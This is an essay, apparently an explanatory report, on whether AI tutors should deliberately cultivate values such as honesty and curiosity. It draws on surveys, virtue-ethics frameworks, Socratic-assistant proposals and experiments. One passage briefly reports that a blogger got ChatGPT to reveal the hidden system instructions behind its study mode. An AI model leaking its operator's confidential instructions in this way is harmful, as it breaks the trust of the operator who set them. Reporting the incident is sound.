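# Should AI Tutors Deliberately Shape Learners' Values?

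## What AI tutors do, and how teaching can change values

An AI tutor is software that teaches a learner through conversation. When a pupil asks about fractions or the causes of a war, the tutor explains, asks a question in return, sets a problem and comments on the pupil's answer. Software has tutored children for decades, but the older "intelligent tutoring systems" ran mostly on hand-written rules and struggled with questions their designers had not planned for, as Burns explains in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (2026). Most AI tutors now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to produce a fluent reply to almost anything.

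AI tutors can discuss anything, so they run into questions of values, such as honesty, that a rule-based fractions program rarely did. Sooner or later a tutor will teach a child who wants to cheat, who has given up, or who asks whether the Crusaders were wicked. The way it praises, refuses, explains and picks examples may affect what that child cares about as well as what she knows. Designers, schools and parents therefore have to decide whether tutors should aim at such effects, for example by trying to make learners more honest, curious or responsible. If tutors should, it is far from obvious who should choose the traits.

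### How an AI tutor is made

A technology company first trains a general model on text, from which the model learns facts, grammar and much about how people talk about right and wrong. In a further round of training, people, or other models working from written principles, compare sample replies, and the company adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. A chatbot's manner (patient, upbeat, a little cautious) comes largely from this stage, as do its principles about what to refuse, how to handle contested moral questions and whether to flatter.

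Makers of school products usually build on a model in this finished state. Khan Academy, a US nonprofit that offers free online lessons, used Google's general model, Gemini, for the visual aids and practice materials that Carter announced in *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms* (2026). A general model becomes a tutor largely through written instructions that it receives before the pupil's first message. The clearest public example is study mode, a tutoring setting in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it runs on "custom system instructions" that the company wrote with teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy, and whose aims include "fostering curiosity". Willison got ChatGPT to reproduce the instructions and printed an extract in *OpenAI* (2025), a post on a software blog. Under these instructions, the model should be "warm,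 patient, and plain-spoken", lead with questions and hints, and not do the user's work, a rule written in capitals. OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly, although this meant accepting some inconsistent behaviour, and it planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its main models later.

Some tutors also store information about the learner. Study mode can use earlier chats to set the level of a lesson, and CSUN, a state university in California, promises its students "examples and tips tailored to you" if they leave memory on. Other products involve a person as well as the AI. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describe a trial in which a human tutor reviewed the replies that Google's LearnLM, a model for teaching, gave to pupils' maths questions.

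Values can enter an AI tutor at several points, and different people control these points. A school can add an instruction about honesty, but it didn't choose the tutor's existing manner. Governments can set conditions, as England has with its product standards for AI in schools. Students also have some control, since they can switch off study mode mid-conversation and return to the ordinary chatbot.

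### Who uses them, and how much they teach

In the spring of 2026, 70% of American teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork in *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 people aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media. Among those users, 68% used general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and only 14% used a dedicated tutor such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo. For most of these users, the "tutor" is therefore a general chatbot whose manner was set by its maker, without any school's involvement.

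The share of US students, from middle school to college, who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to survey data from the research organisation RAND reported in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). Heavy reliance is less common. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that one teenager in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help in the autumn of 2025. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet 55% of American 11-year-olds have used one, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17, in which nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or in moments of stress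 and loneliness.

Any effect AI tutors have on values will reach some learners more than others, at least for now. Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, found that better-off American parents use AI more and also encourage their teenagers to use it more. A national programme such as El Salvador's could spread one tutor much more widely.

Reviews of how AI tutors affect learning are cautiously positive. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold, 2026) is a running meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics. Its third version pools 24 studies into an effect size of 0.40 (the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores), with a wide range of plausible values from 0.14 to 0.67. Burns reads four randomised trials of carefully designed tutors as showing substantial gains. However, *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from NSSA,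 a tutoring research group at Stanford University, rates the effectiveness of AI tutoring without human oversight as unknown.

### Skills, values and virtues

A pupil who can cite a source correctly has a skill. If she also thinks people deserve credit for their work, she holds a value, which is something she considers worth pursuing or respecting and which guides her choices. If she routinely credits others, even when nobody would notice, and feels uneasy when she has forgotten to, she has a character trait, or virtue, which is a stable disposition to notice, feel and act in a certain way. Many people know how to cite but don't bother, and many who sincerely value honesty still copy when a deadline is close.

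Each of these also needs its own kind of evidence. A test can measure a skill in an hour and a questionnaire can record the values a learner professes, but a trait shows only over time and across situations. The gains in mathematics therefore don't show that a tutor can make learners honest.

Writers on character education usually sort virtues into four kinds. *The AI Era Could Be Character Education's Defining Moment*, from the Jubilee Centre, a British research centre on character, uses this scheme. Moral virtues, such as honesty and justice, concern how to treat people rightly. Intellectual virtues, such as curiosity, are traits of good thinking. Civic virtues, such as civility and cooperation, concern life in a community. Performance virtues, such as perseverance and self-regulation, help a person achieve her aims, whether good or bad.

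The borders between these kinds of virtue are imprecise. The Jubilee Centre lists responsibility for one's own learning as a moral virtue, like honesty, but doing one's share of a group project looks like a civic virtue, and finishing the reading one promised to finish looks like a performance virtue. The Centre also gives a special place to practical wisdom, the judgement of what is worth doing in particular circumstances, which a person needs when, say, honesty and kindness conflict. The borders matter because some people would let a tutor teach only the intellectual virtues, and it is hard to decide whether a trait that fits more than one category should be allowed.

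### How a tutor can affect values

The most obvious way an AI tutor can change a learner's values is to state a norm, such as that copying is unfair to classmates or that guesses should be labeled as guesses. A parent who reads the transcript can see the norm and object to it.

Modelling is a less overt way to teach values. A tutor that admits an error, or separates what historians know from what they suspect, shows the pupil careful thinking without recommending it. Rose Luckin, a professor of learner-centred design at University College London, argues in *AI Tutors Support 16 Percent of Learning* (Social Science Space, 2026) that an AI tutor cannot show what it is to wrestle with provisional knowledge, because it does not understand evidence and has no experience of difficulty. This looks too strong as a claim about what appears on the screen. Current models can set out conflicting evidence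 and revise an answer in the light of it, and a child might well learn from seeing this whether or not the model understands the evidence, much as children learn from characters in novels. Luckin does have a point about the force of the example, though, because a teacher who admits a mistake in front of thirty pupils risks embarrassment and a chatbot does not.

Praise shows pupils what counts as doing well. A tutor can praise a right answer, speed, a second attempt or an awkward question, and a pupil who gets one kind of praise all year may come to care about what it rewards. Silence where she expected praise can have a similar effect. The design choices can be fine-grained. Khan Academy has redesigned Khanmigo so that a pupil who asks for help before trying a problem gets little more than a hint and some encouragement, while a pupil who gives a wrong answer gets help automatically, as Barshay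 reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (2026). Its founder, Sal Khan, also plans to give pupils "credit" for reworking a mistake with the tutor, which could teach persistence but could also teach pupils that the credit is the reason to rework a mistake.

Examples and tasks convey values even when nobody states them. A history tutor can illustrate courage with a general or with a striking miner, and a year of such choices gives a pupil some idea of whom to admire. The evidence that task choice matters comes from learning outcomes. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes an experiment by a University of Pennsylvania team with close to 800 Taiwanese high-school students, all learning to program with the same tutor. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems. The software kept adjusting the difficulty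 for each student in the other half, and that group did better on the final exam. Because the experiment concerned programming, it leaves open whether task choice affects values as much.

A refusal tells the pupil that something is off limits, with or without a reason, and gives her a motive to leave. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where Khanmigo was set up to coach pupils without giving them answers. Nearly every pupil tried it, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Learning gains were about what Khan Academy's exercises produce without AI. Barshay adds that many pupils tried to get answers from the tutor and largely stopped using it once it refused. Blocking a tool outright has a similar weakness.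 In Common Sense Media's survey, 59% of the teenagers who had met a block on a school network or device got round it by using their own device.

One remark about honesty probably does very little, but the same nudge, in the same tone, several times a week for a year could have more effect. A tutor with a memory could also fit the nudge to each child, and a popular model could repeat it to millions of children at once, whereas a human teacher's quirks reach one classroom. But this depends on children using the tutor. NSSA cites trials in two school districts in which 40% to 47% of the pupils left to work alone with an AI reading platform never used it. Those who did averaged two to five minutes a week, for four to five weeks in all. Months of influence therefore seem more likely to come from general chatbots, which children choose for themselves, than from school tutors that many pupils don't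 use.

### Deliberate or incidental, open or concealed

Shaping is deliberate when designers build a tutor so that learners come to hold a chosen value or trait, and incidental when the tutor changes learners' values in a way nobody designed. Suppose a company trains its model to please users, and the model overpraises weak essays. Pupils may then come to expect praise for a first draft, even though nobody wanted that result.

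Shaping also differs in whether the people affected can find out about it. Study mode's shaping is deliberate and mostly open, because OpenAI announced that it wanted to foster curiosity. It would have been concealed if the company had put the same aim into its instructions without saying so. Even so, the openness is only partial, since a blog post for adults does not inform a child, and the wording behind the announcement came out only through Willison's prompting. Incidental shaping is seldom strictly concealed, because nobody can hide an effect they don't know about. But if a company discovers that its tutor makes pupils crave praise, finds that this keeps them coming back, and leaves it running without telling anyone, the shaping has arguably become deliberate and concealed, even though the software hasn't changed.

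### The essay due tomorrow

One case will serve throughout. A twelve-year-old asks her tutor to write the history essay that she must hand in tomorrow as her own.

In a Common Sense Media survey, a quarter of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork said they sometimes use an answer as it is, and 31% said they rewrite one to sound like them. Many would not be sure whether they were breaking a rule, since 35% of all teenagers surveyed did not know or understand their school's rules on AI. The easiest way for a chatbot to respond to an essay assignment is to write the essay. The AI Mode in Google's search engine completed every homework assignment that Common Sense Media's testers gave it.

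A tutor can decline to write a student's assignment in several ways. It might appeal to honesty: "I won't write this for you to hand in as yours, because your teacher would believe something about you that isn't true. An honest page is worth more than a perfect one you didn't write. Let's start on yours."

It might ask questions that make her think about honesty for herself, such as "What does your teacher hope to find out from this essay?" or "If I wrote it and she praised you for it, what would you think of the praise?"

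Or it might state the school's rule and offer help: "Your school asks for essays in your own words, so I can't write this one. I can help you plan it tonight. What question did your teacher set?"

The student doesn't get a ready-made essay in any of these cases, but the reasons she gets differ. When the tutor appeals to honesty, it gives her a moral standard and an argument for it. When it asks her questions, it gives no verdict, though the question about praise fairly strongly suggests a particular answer. When it cites the rule, it reports what the school has decided without judging whether the school is right.

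Some people want designers to make tutors that deliberately and openly teach character, including honesty and other widely shared virtues. Others would limit deliberate shaping to intellectual virtues, such as curiosity and care with evidence, and let learners use these to reach their own moral conclusions. Still others want the tutor to teach its subject, follow the school's rules, and leave values to families, teachers and the learners themselves.

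## The case for teaching character on purpose

The fullest case for tutors that openly teach character comes from followers of Aristotle, who held that a virtue makes someone both a good person and good at her role. Lyon's *Virtue and medical ethics education* (2021) applies this to medicine, where virtue leads a doctor to heal well. By the same reasoning, a pupil's role is to learn, and some of the traits that make her good at learning, such as honesty about what she doesn't know, also make her a better person.

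The Jubilee Centre (2022) has turned these ideas into a framework for schools.

### How character grows

According to the Centre, children first pick up habits from the people around them. A child sees her father return extra change in a shop and does the same. She becomes honest by acting honestly, and brave by acting bravely. Lessons and stories give her words for what she is doing and reasons for it. In late adolescence she starts to question the habits she grew up with, keeping some and revising others. The Centre sums this up by saying that character is "caught", "taught" and "sought".

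As the Centre reads Aristotle, an adult's virtue has no moral value unless she has sought it for herself, a condition that a designer could easily overlook. Harrison, who directs the Centre, warns in *Cultivating Character Virtues in 12-18 Year Olds for Responsible Use of AI* (2025) that without this step character becomes "a form of behaviour control". By this standard, a tutor would have failed if it got pupils to act honestly through steady praise but never brought them to think about honesty for themselves.

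The Centre also divides each virtue into seven parts. An honest pupil notices when a situation calls for honesty, knows what honesty means and why it matters, feels uneasy about deceiving people, thinks of herself as honest, wants to act honestly, can reason about hard cases, and tells the truth. These parts can develop at different speeds.

When two virtues conflict, Aristotelians rely on practical wisdom rather than a ranking of the virtues. Han's *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education?* describes a model by Kristjánsson and the psychologist Blaine Fowers that breaks practical wisdom into four capacities. Suppose a friend whose mother is ill begs a girl to let him copy her homework. She has to recognize that the request involves both loyalty and honesty, feel sympathy without letting it decide the matter, have some idea of what a good life with friends looks like, and weigh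 the two claims. She might then phone him and work through the problems with him.

Nobody has shown that children develop in exactly this way. The Centre calls its model of moral development tentative and "somewhat speculative", and keeps it largely because teachers say it fits their experience of pupils. The argument for tutors depends only on the more general claim that people acquire traits through practice, example and reflection, which is much easier to believe.

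### From the purpose of education to the tutor

The case for teaching character starts from the purpose of education. The Jubilee Centre holds that schools should help children to flourish, and that competence is only part of flourishing. In the Centre's *Knowledge, Skills and Character in Universities*, Harrison adds that character determines how people use their knowledge and skills, and that people without it may misuse both. Few people would deny this about education as a whole, but it doesn't follow that every teaching tool must serve the whole purpose. A swimming instructor, for example, helps a child towards a good life by teaching her to swim, and isn't expected to teach her about justice too.

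Learning itself depends on some virtues, which gives defenders of character teaching the close link they need between virtue and lessons. A pupil who hands in a chatbot's work learns little from it, and a tutor can't help with confusion that a pupil hides. The Jubilee Centre also argues that pupils need "productive struggle", the effort of thinking a problem through before they turn to AI, and that perseverance develops only through difficulty.

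A tutor can refuse to write essays and insist on a first attempt without trying to make the pupil honest, but the pupil can avoid those rules by opening different software. Harrison points out that parents struggle to regulate their children's technology despite having plenty of tools to do so, and that teachers struggle to keep AI out of assessed work. Elias, in *Social-Emotional Competencies and Character are at the Foundation of Education* (2025), wants students who will use AI well "even when no one is looking".

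That argument seems right, but it supports teaching only the traits that learning needs, such as perseverance and honesty about one's own work. Compassion and gratitude, which are also on the Centre's list of virtues, mostly aren't needed for learning, so the case for having a mathematics tutor teach them has to rest on the broader claim about a good life.

The case is stronger for AI tutors because they can be present when a child is tempted to cheat. If people become honest by doing honest things, a good time to teach honesty is when someone has a real chance to be dishonest, and parents and teachers usually miss those moments. A child tempted at ten at night to hand in an essay she didn't write is probably alone at a screen where the tutor is available. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* describes AI maths coaches and a seemingly caring listener that children can turn to at any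 hour.

The tutor is present when a pupil is tempted to cheat, partly because the temptation is to have a chatbot write the essay. If she dislikes the tutor's advice, she can switch to a chatbot that will write it for her, much as the pupils in the Tennessee trial drifted away from Khanmigo. Lecturing her on integrity at that moment may only make her leave sooner. Helping her with the opening paragraph gives her a reason to stay, as well as the practice that the Aristotelian account calls for.

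Defenders also appeal to openness. According to the Centre, schools always provide some form of character education, so the sensible question is whether they have planned and thought about it or left it to chance. If the same is true of tutors, which many people dispute, a company with no declared aim may influence pupils just as much as one that says it wants to make them more honest. Declaring the aim gives parents something to read, argue with and check the tutor against. Elias observes that clear value statements about learning and academic integrity are not yet the norm even in schools.

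Researchers can learn something about an unstated aim by recording what a tutor praises and refuses, but they have no declared standard to compare the results with. Requiring companies to state their aims also doesn't settle how ambitious those aims should be. A company could comply by publishing a short list of effects it tries to avoid.

### Proposals for AI

Harrison's paper sketches how software might teach character. It grew out of a talk at the Universitat Internacional de Catalunya, which the Jubilee Centre says was creating an app to help 12- to 18-year-olds reflect on their character and civic values. Pupils would identify the ethical problem in a dilemma about AI, match virtues to definitions, watch clips of admirable people and explain what they admire, and say what they would do in a hard case before getting automated feedback.

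These exercises cover noticing, knowing, identity and reasoning, which are four of the Centre's seven parts of a virtue. They do not deal directly with the other three, feeling, motivation and action, although Harrison suggests links to activities outside the app. Harrison had never used an app for character education and says research on what works is "behind the curve".

The paper also sets aside the "caught" part of character as less relevant to an app, despite Harrison's view that virtues are "primarily caught". That is reasonable for a set of exercises, but an AI tutor's manner affects every reply, so a pupil might catch a good deal from it.

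Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based medical ethics education*, propose using language models to help teach ethics to medical students, both as exemplars and as advisers. They note that medical schools teach principles such as confidentiality but spare little time or staff for ethics, and that students and clinicians often report feeling unprepared for ethically difficult situations.

As an exemplar, the model would act virtuously while discussing a case. Its designers could build it around what the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse calls v-rules, instructions such as "act honestly" or "act compassionately". In the article's example, ChatGPT advises a doctor who has to tell a patient that he has stage 4 stomach cancer. It suggests supportive words and recommends acknowledging the patient's distress and giving him time to absorb the news.

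As an adviser, the model would offer a view for the student to examine. Okamoto and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Alison Hills, who distinguishes advice from testimony. A student who treats the model's answer as testimony accepts it because the model gave it, while one who treats it as advice works out which considerations led to the answer and whether they are good ones. Okamoto and colleagues would count the teaching as a failure if students simply did what the model recommended.

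They call the model a "second-best" tool, worse than a virtuous human teacher but perhaps better than a medical school that offers almost no ethics teaching. Their argument therefore depends on what the learner would have instead. A twelve-year-old usually has parents, teachers and friends who already influence her character, so the argument applies better to a child who has little adult company in the evenings than to schoolchildren in general.

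Okamoto and colleagues did not think the unmodified models of the time were good enough. They cite earlier work in which ChatGPT, asked for an ethical analysis of a complex medical case, relied mainly on four standard principles and drew on virtue ethics only when the prompt called for it. Models have improved greatly since, but whoever writes a tutor's instructions still strongly influences which virtues a student sees. Co-author Tsutomu Sawai was more confident in Hiroshima University's *Japanese researchers argue ChatGPT is ready to teach medical ethics*, where he called the models ready for students to use, though not as definitive sources.

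The article contains no new data and says that the usefulness of models in promoting virtue is an empirical question. Other proposals are at a similar stage. Grand Canyon University's *Enhancing Character with AI* recommends simulated ethical scenarios and real-time feedback alongside human teachers, but reports no trial. AI MedEd Observatory's *What Can AI Do in Medical Education?* describes a study in which ChatGPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a practice case on each of 28 topics from the Turkish Medical Association's ethical declarations, and two faculty members reviewed the results. Such a review can show whether the cases are sound, but not whether working through them makes anyone more ethical.

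*Integrating large language models into medical undergraduate laboratory course* (Wang, 2026) tested an intervention aimed at improving students' "bioethical competence". The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that it lacked random assignment. Competence is closer to a skill than to a trait, so even a large gain would not show whether students' character had changed.

### Whether software can be an exemplar

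An exemplar is someone whose conduct others admire and try to follow. Han reviews several psychological reasons why exemplars might work. People who see someone behave better than they do may compare themselves unfavorably and try to improve. Seeing such behavior can also produce an uplifting emotion that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls elevation. In several studies, people who felt it became more willing to help others or to donate. The aim is emulation, which Han distinguishes from imitation. A pupil who copies a tutor's phrase "I might be wrong" is imitating the tutor, but she is emulating it if she understands why careful people say this and goes back to check her own measurements in the science lab.

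Han also makes a less convincing argument from computer science. AI systems that learn from examples have outperformed systems that follow hand-written rules, and Han infers that children, too, need moral examples more than rules. Han accepts that human learning is far more complicated and involves emotions such as admiration, but thinks these differences make examples even more necessary. They might equally make something else necessary, such as practice or affection.

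Many people will object that an AI tutor has no character, so there is nothing in it to admire. The Jubilee Centre says that a good teacher needs to be a person of good character, and a contributor to its *Reflections on Character* describes AI as, at root, a combination of mathematics, science, hardware and software. For Aristotle, a person acts virtuously only if she chooses the act for its own sake and from a firm disposition. A tutor gives up nothing when it declines to write an essay, whereas a classmate who hands in her own weak essay when she could have cheated risks a bad mark.

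Okamoto and colleagues concede that language models lack authentic compassion, but reply that what matters is whether the learner becomes virtuous by emulating what she sees. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who explains virtue by pointing to admirable people, accepts fictional characters as exemplars, and ethics teachers already use novels and films.

Fiction does show that an exemplar needn't exist. Readers have learned something about courage from Atticus Finch, the lawyer in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. But within the novel Atticus has a character, which he shows by defending a Black man falsely accused of rape. Much of the town turns on him for it, and his children suffer too. Readers admire him largely because of what he is willing to bear. An AI tutor's replies about fractions contain no such story. The nearer equivalent to Atticus would be a character in a story that the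 tutor tells or discusses, and the objection doesn't apply to that.

Readers also know that Atticus is invented, whereas a child who talks to a tutor every evening may come to believe that it cares about her. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that advice might carry more weight if students thought it came from a human, but note that this disguise would conflict with transparency. On the other hand, a pupil can ask a tutor why it gave its advice and how that advice applies to her, which she can't do with a character in a novel.

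The disguise may not be necessary. Okamoto and colleagues cite an experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), who showed people ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem, a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. The advice had about the same effect on people's judgements whether they believed it came from ChatGPT or from a human. However, the experiment tested single judgements, which are very different from traits. The paper's title, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, also points to a problem for the proposal, because an exemplar that influences people should at least be consistent.

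The objection is stronger for some traits than for others. An AI tutor can model careful thinking on the screen, whether or not any real thought lies behind it. But being courageous or generous means risking or giving up something of one's own, so a tutor can hardly demonstrate these traits, though it can describe them.

A tutor might also teach a virtue without exemplifying it. Kristjánsson and Fowers compare practical wisdom to the decathlon, in which an athlete has to balance ten events. Han uses this comparison to conclude that only successful decathletes can advise others on balancing the events, but many good coaches were never champions. As Okamoto and colleagues acknowledge, Aristotle put habit ahead of imitation. If he was right, a tutor could do much of its work as a coach, by setting up practice and asking good questions, and leave the role of exemplar to people. Han expects friends,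 family and teachers to be the most influential exemplars anyway, and a tutor could point a pupil to them, for instance by asking whether anyone she knows has owned up to something difficult.

### The virtue or only its vocabulary

After a year with an AI tutor that teaches character, a pupil might be able to define integrity, recognise it in a story and argue about it well. The Jubilee Centre calls this "virtue literacy" and considers it essential to character, but warns that knowing about the virtues does not necessarily change behaviour. Language models are well suited to teaching virtue literacy because pupils can practise noticing, understanding and reasoning in conversation. But the pupil may learn only what to say. Automated feedback could make this worse by rewarding the approved answer, and a bored pupil can ask another chatbot to answer for her.

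Schoolwork with a tutor involves real choices, which a set of exercises does not. Writing the essay oneself, admitting to having skipped the reading and checking a doubtful source are small acts of honesty or diligence, and on the Aristotelian account a few hundred of them could become a habit. But the habit might not carry over to other settings. A pupil may label her guesses as guesses in the chat, where this earns praise, and still bluff in class. The Jubilee Centre also argues that civility and cooperation depend on dealing with peers, so a tutor that took over more of the school day could weaken these virtues even while teaching pupils about them.

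To tell whether pupils have gained a virtue or only learned its vocabulary, researchers would have to watch what pupils do when the tutor is absent and nobody has mentioned honesty. They could look at how often pupils credit their sources in handwritten work, or whether they point out when a teacher's adding mistake has raised their mark. The Centre advises caution about pupils' reports of their own character, and recommends measuring only one or two parts of a virtue at a time, preferably from more than one source. Researchers have tried to measure such changes in trials of character programmes taught by people, but neither Harrison nor Okamoto and colleagues report a test of this kind for AI.

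## The case for teaching only good thinking

Some traits, such as curiosity and care with evidence, help a pupil in almost every lesson, and few parents object to them. Defenders of a middle position would let an AI tutor cultivate these intellectual virtues on purpose. The tutor could also help a pupil reason about a moral question, for instance by asking what she means by "fair" or whether her facts are right, but would not steer her toward a particular answer.

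Part of the appeal is political, since parents who disagree about religion or patriotism can mostly agree that a child should check a claim before repeating it. Teaching only good thinking also offers some protection against the tutor's own mistakes. If a popular tutor taught millions of children a bad moral conclusion, those who had learned to ask for reasons would have a better chance of noticing the error.

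### Good thinking as an aim of education

The philosopher Harvey Siegel has defended critical thinking as an educational ideal since 1980. For him, a critical thinker can assess reasons and is disposed to act on them, so a student who analyzes arguments in exams but ignores them elsewhere falls short. His main argument for the ideal is the moral one that teachers owe pupils respect as persons, which includes giving them reasons they are free to question.

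Jason Baehr and Heather Battaly, two philosophers who work on intellectual virtue, put more weight on character. An open-minded student looks for counterarguments even when nobody has asked for them, because she wants to know whether she is wrong. Battaly doubts that there are clear rules for teaching such traits, but suggests explaining the virtue, showing people who have it and giving students plenty of practice. An Aristotelian would teach honesty in much the same way. A curious and careful person can still cheat people, which is the obvious worry about teaching only intellectual virtues. Defenders of the middle position accept this and rely on families and schools to teach moral virtues.

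Teachers have long used a version of this approach with children. In the "community of inquiry", which Matthew Lipman and Ann Margaret Sharp developed for school philosophy lessons, a class reads a story, then picks a question the story raises and discusses it. The teacher presses for reasons and counterexamples but doesn't give the answer.

### A Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed software that does something similar for one person at a time. They chose this design after rejecting two others. One was a machine that works out the right action and tells people to do it. Its users would act on faith and might lose the ability to judge for themselves, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling.

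The other is an adviser that works from the user's own values. For example, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu imagined a version that Catholic experts would set up for people who want to be good Catholics. Lara and Deckers object that the user never has to understand how the advice follows from her values, or ask whether those values are good. If the machine broke down, she might make no better decisions than she did before using it.

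With the Socratic assistant, the user proposes an answer, the assistant questions it, and the user decides. Suppose the twelve-year-old with an essay due tomorrow says that handing in a chatbot's work is fine because everyone does it and it hurts nobody.

The assistant would check her facts. According to Common Sense Media's survey, "everyone does it" is false. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to ask for a revised judgement when the first one rests on a false premise.

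The assistant would also check whether she uses her terms consistently. If she uses "help" to mean both a spelling check and a ghostwritten essay, it would point out the two meanings and ask which she has in mind.

The assistant would then check the girl's logic. Even if everyone did copy, it wouldn't follow that copying is fair. The assistant would also look for conflicts between her judgements. She might have been furious last month when a classmate copied her homework, although that hurt nobody either. Lara and Deckers give the example of someone who defends one action because it serves everyone's happiness, and another out of respect for a person, regardless of its effect on everyone's happiness. The assistant would ask this person for a further principle that reconciles the two.

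A fourth check compares her view with the main positions in ethical theory, with common sense and with the law. If her view is far from all of them, the assistant tells her so and invites her to think again, without saying that they are right.

The last two checks are more practical. The assistant would warn her if she was in a poor state to decide, for example because she was tired or hungry. Lara and Deckers imagine sensors that monitor the user's body, but a clock would be enough for a child working at ten at night. Once she had decided, the assistant would help her act, perhaps by drafting a message asking her teacher for another day.

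Much of this was speculative when they wrote. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, still described conversation with machines as slow and at times ineffective. Today's models can do all of these checks except the bodily monitoring in conversation, and a company could set most of them up with a page of instructions. *Maike* describes a chatbot that asks student writers to state their assumptions and evidence instead of writing the text for them, although its designers had not yet evaluated it in classrooms.

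It is less clear that the questioning would change what a pupil does. Lara and Deckers admit that their assistant can only correct faults in thinking, and that people with good judgement may still fail to act on it because of strong emotions or a weak will. They hope that good arguments will gradually change what people want. Lara also expects people to be more motivated by conclusions they worked out themselves. Both ideas are plausible, but neither paper tests them.

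The learner's age also matters. Lara's case for active participation is about people being educated "at least at an advanced age", and the Jubilee Centre expects children to start questioning their habits only in late adolescence. An eight-year-old may not yet have many considered views for a Socratic assistant to examine.

A pupil can also answer a tutor's questions without reflecting. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* makes this point about recommendation chatbots, whose users may answer every question from the same strong desire, and proposes more searching questions. This could backfire in a tutor, given how many pupils in the Tennessee trial gradually stopped using Khanmigo. A gentler option is to answer the pupil's question but leave something open. In the online experiment reported in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, people whose chatbot ended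 its answers with a hint at something interesting put more effort into gathering information and considered the decision from more perspectives than people with simple chatbots.

### An AI in the discussion group

A pupil alone with a tutor misses the disagreement that other children bring to a community of inquiry. Lara doubts that users could feel much fellowship with a machine. But an AI can also join a group of people, and *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when it does.

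The researchers recruited 217 university students online and gave them a dilemma about a self-driving car. The car could sacrifice its passenger by swerving to save ten pedestrians, stay on course to protect the passenger, or choose at random. Each student answered alone, discussed the case by text in a group of three for ten minutes, and answered again. In 31 groups, all three members were human. In the others, the third member was an AI built on GPT-5 that posed as a student. The AI was supportive and sought consensus in 29 groups, and was sceptical and contrarian in 33. Fewer than three in ten of the students who had an AI in their group spotted it.

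The researchers then measured the share of each student's claims that came with a reason or a qualification, such as "in some cases". The average was 76% in the all-human groups, 77% with the contrarian AI and 86% with the supportive one. Only the supportive AI's advantage over the all-human groups was statistically significant. This is awkward for supporters of Socratic teaching, because the AI that questioned people's ideas did not measurably improve their reasoning.

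The evidence is thin for Jin and colleagues' claim that the contrarian AI broadened the range of moral concerns students raised. The only significant increase was in words about care, which already dominated the discussion in every group. Groups with either AI also moved less between moral themes, which could mean better focus or less exploration.

About a fifth of the students changed their decision, and the differences between conditions were not significant. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether a tutor can improve reasoning without steering conclusions. The predicted chance of a change was 30% with the contrarian AI and 17% without any AI, and the plausible range for the first figure ran from 15% to 51%. The AI also replaced a person, so some of the effects may come from having one fewer human in the group. A school could hardly disguise its AI as the study did, since Jin and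 colleagues call transparency essential in real teaching. The study does show that a chatbot's manner can affect how adults argue within ten minutes, so manner is a serious design choice for tutors.

### Curiosity and the ready-made answer

An AI tutor left in its default state may still affect a child's intellectual virtues. In *Curiosity and Metacognition*, Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) review research on curiosity and argue that chatbots' usual behaviour could weaken it in several ways.

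People are most curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge that looks small enough to close. A fluent, confident answer can hide the gap, and so can a chatbot that agrees with whatever the pupil already assumed. In preliminary results that the review cites, 13- and 14-year-olds who trusted chatbots highly often accepted the first answer and stopped exploring. Part of the worry is that answers may be false, which happens less often with newer models, but a correct answer can end an inquiry just as quickly.

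Chatbots can also take over work that students should do themselves. Deciding what to ask next and judging what one has found are tiring, and novices will readily leave both to a chatbot. Desvaux and colleagues cite a study in which students who used a language model reported less mental effort but produced poorer analysis. Finally, students may feel less in charge of their own learning. In *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) similarly fear that persuasive feedback and ready-made answers will make students think alike.

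In their review, Desvaux and colleagues extrapolate much of their case from research on search engines, mental effort and self-directed study. They acknowledge that the evidence on language models and curiosity "remains thin". Their argument is a good reason to run trials, but it doesn't establish that chatbots have made children less curious.

The evidence that software can encourage curiosity is somewhat better. In one experiment, primary school pupils read short texts, such as one about living conditions on Mars. An on-screen character gave them a cue such as "using powerful spaceships" and prompted them to turn it into a question. Afterwards the children were better at asking such questions without help. Experts once had to write these cues by hand, but language models can now produce ones that work about as well. In another study, children who read with a robot that guessed and showed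 enthusiasm for learning explored more freely than children whose robot did not.

These gains may not last or spread. One training programme made children better at judging what they did and didn't know, but the improvement had disappeared by the delayed test. Struggling pupils often benefit most from such training, while stronger pupils may gain nothing. A Turkish programme that trained teachers to foster curiosity was associated with better science scores, but it relied on people rather than software.

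### Questions that lead

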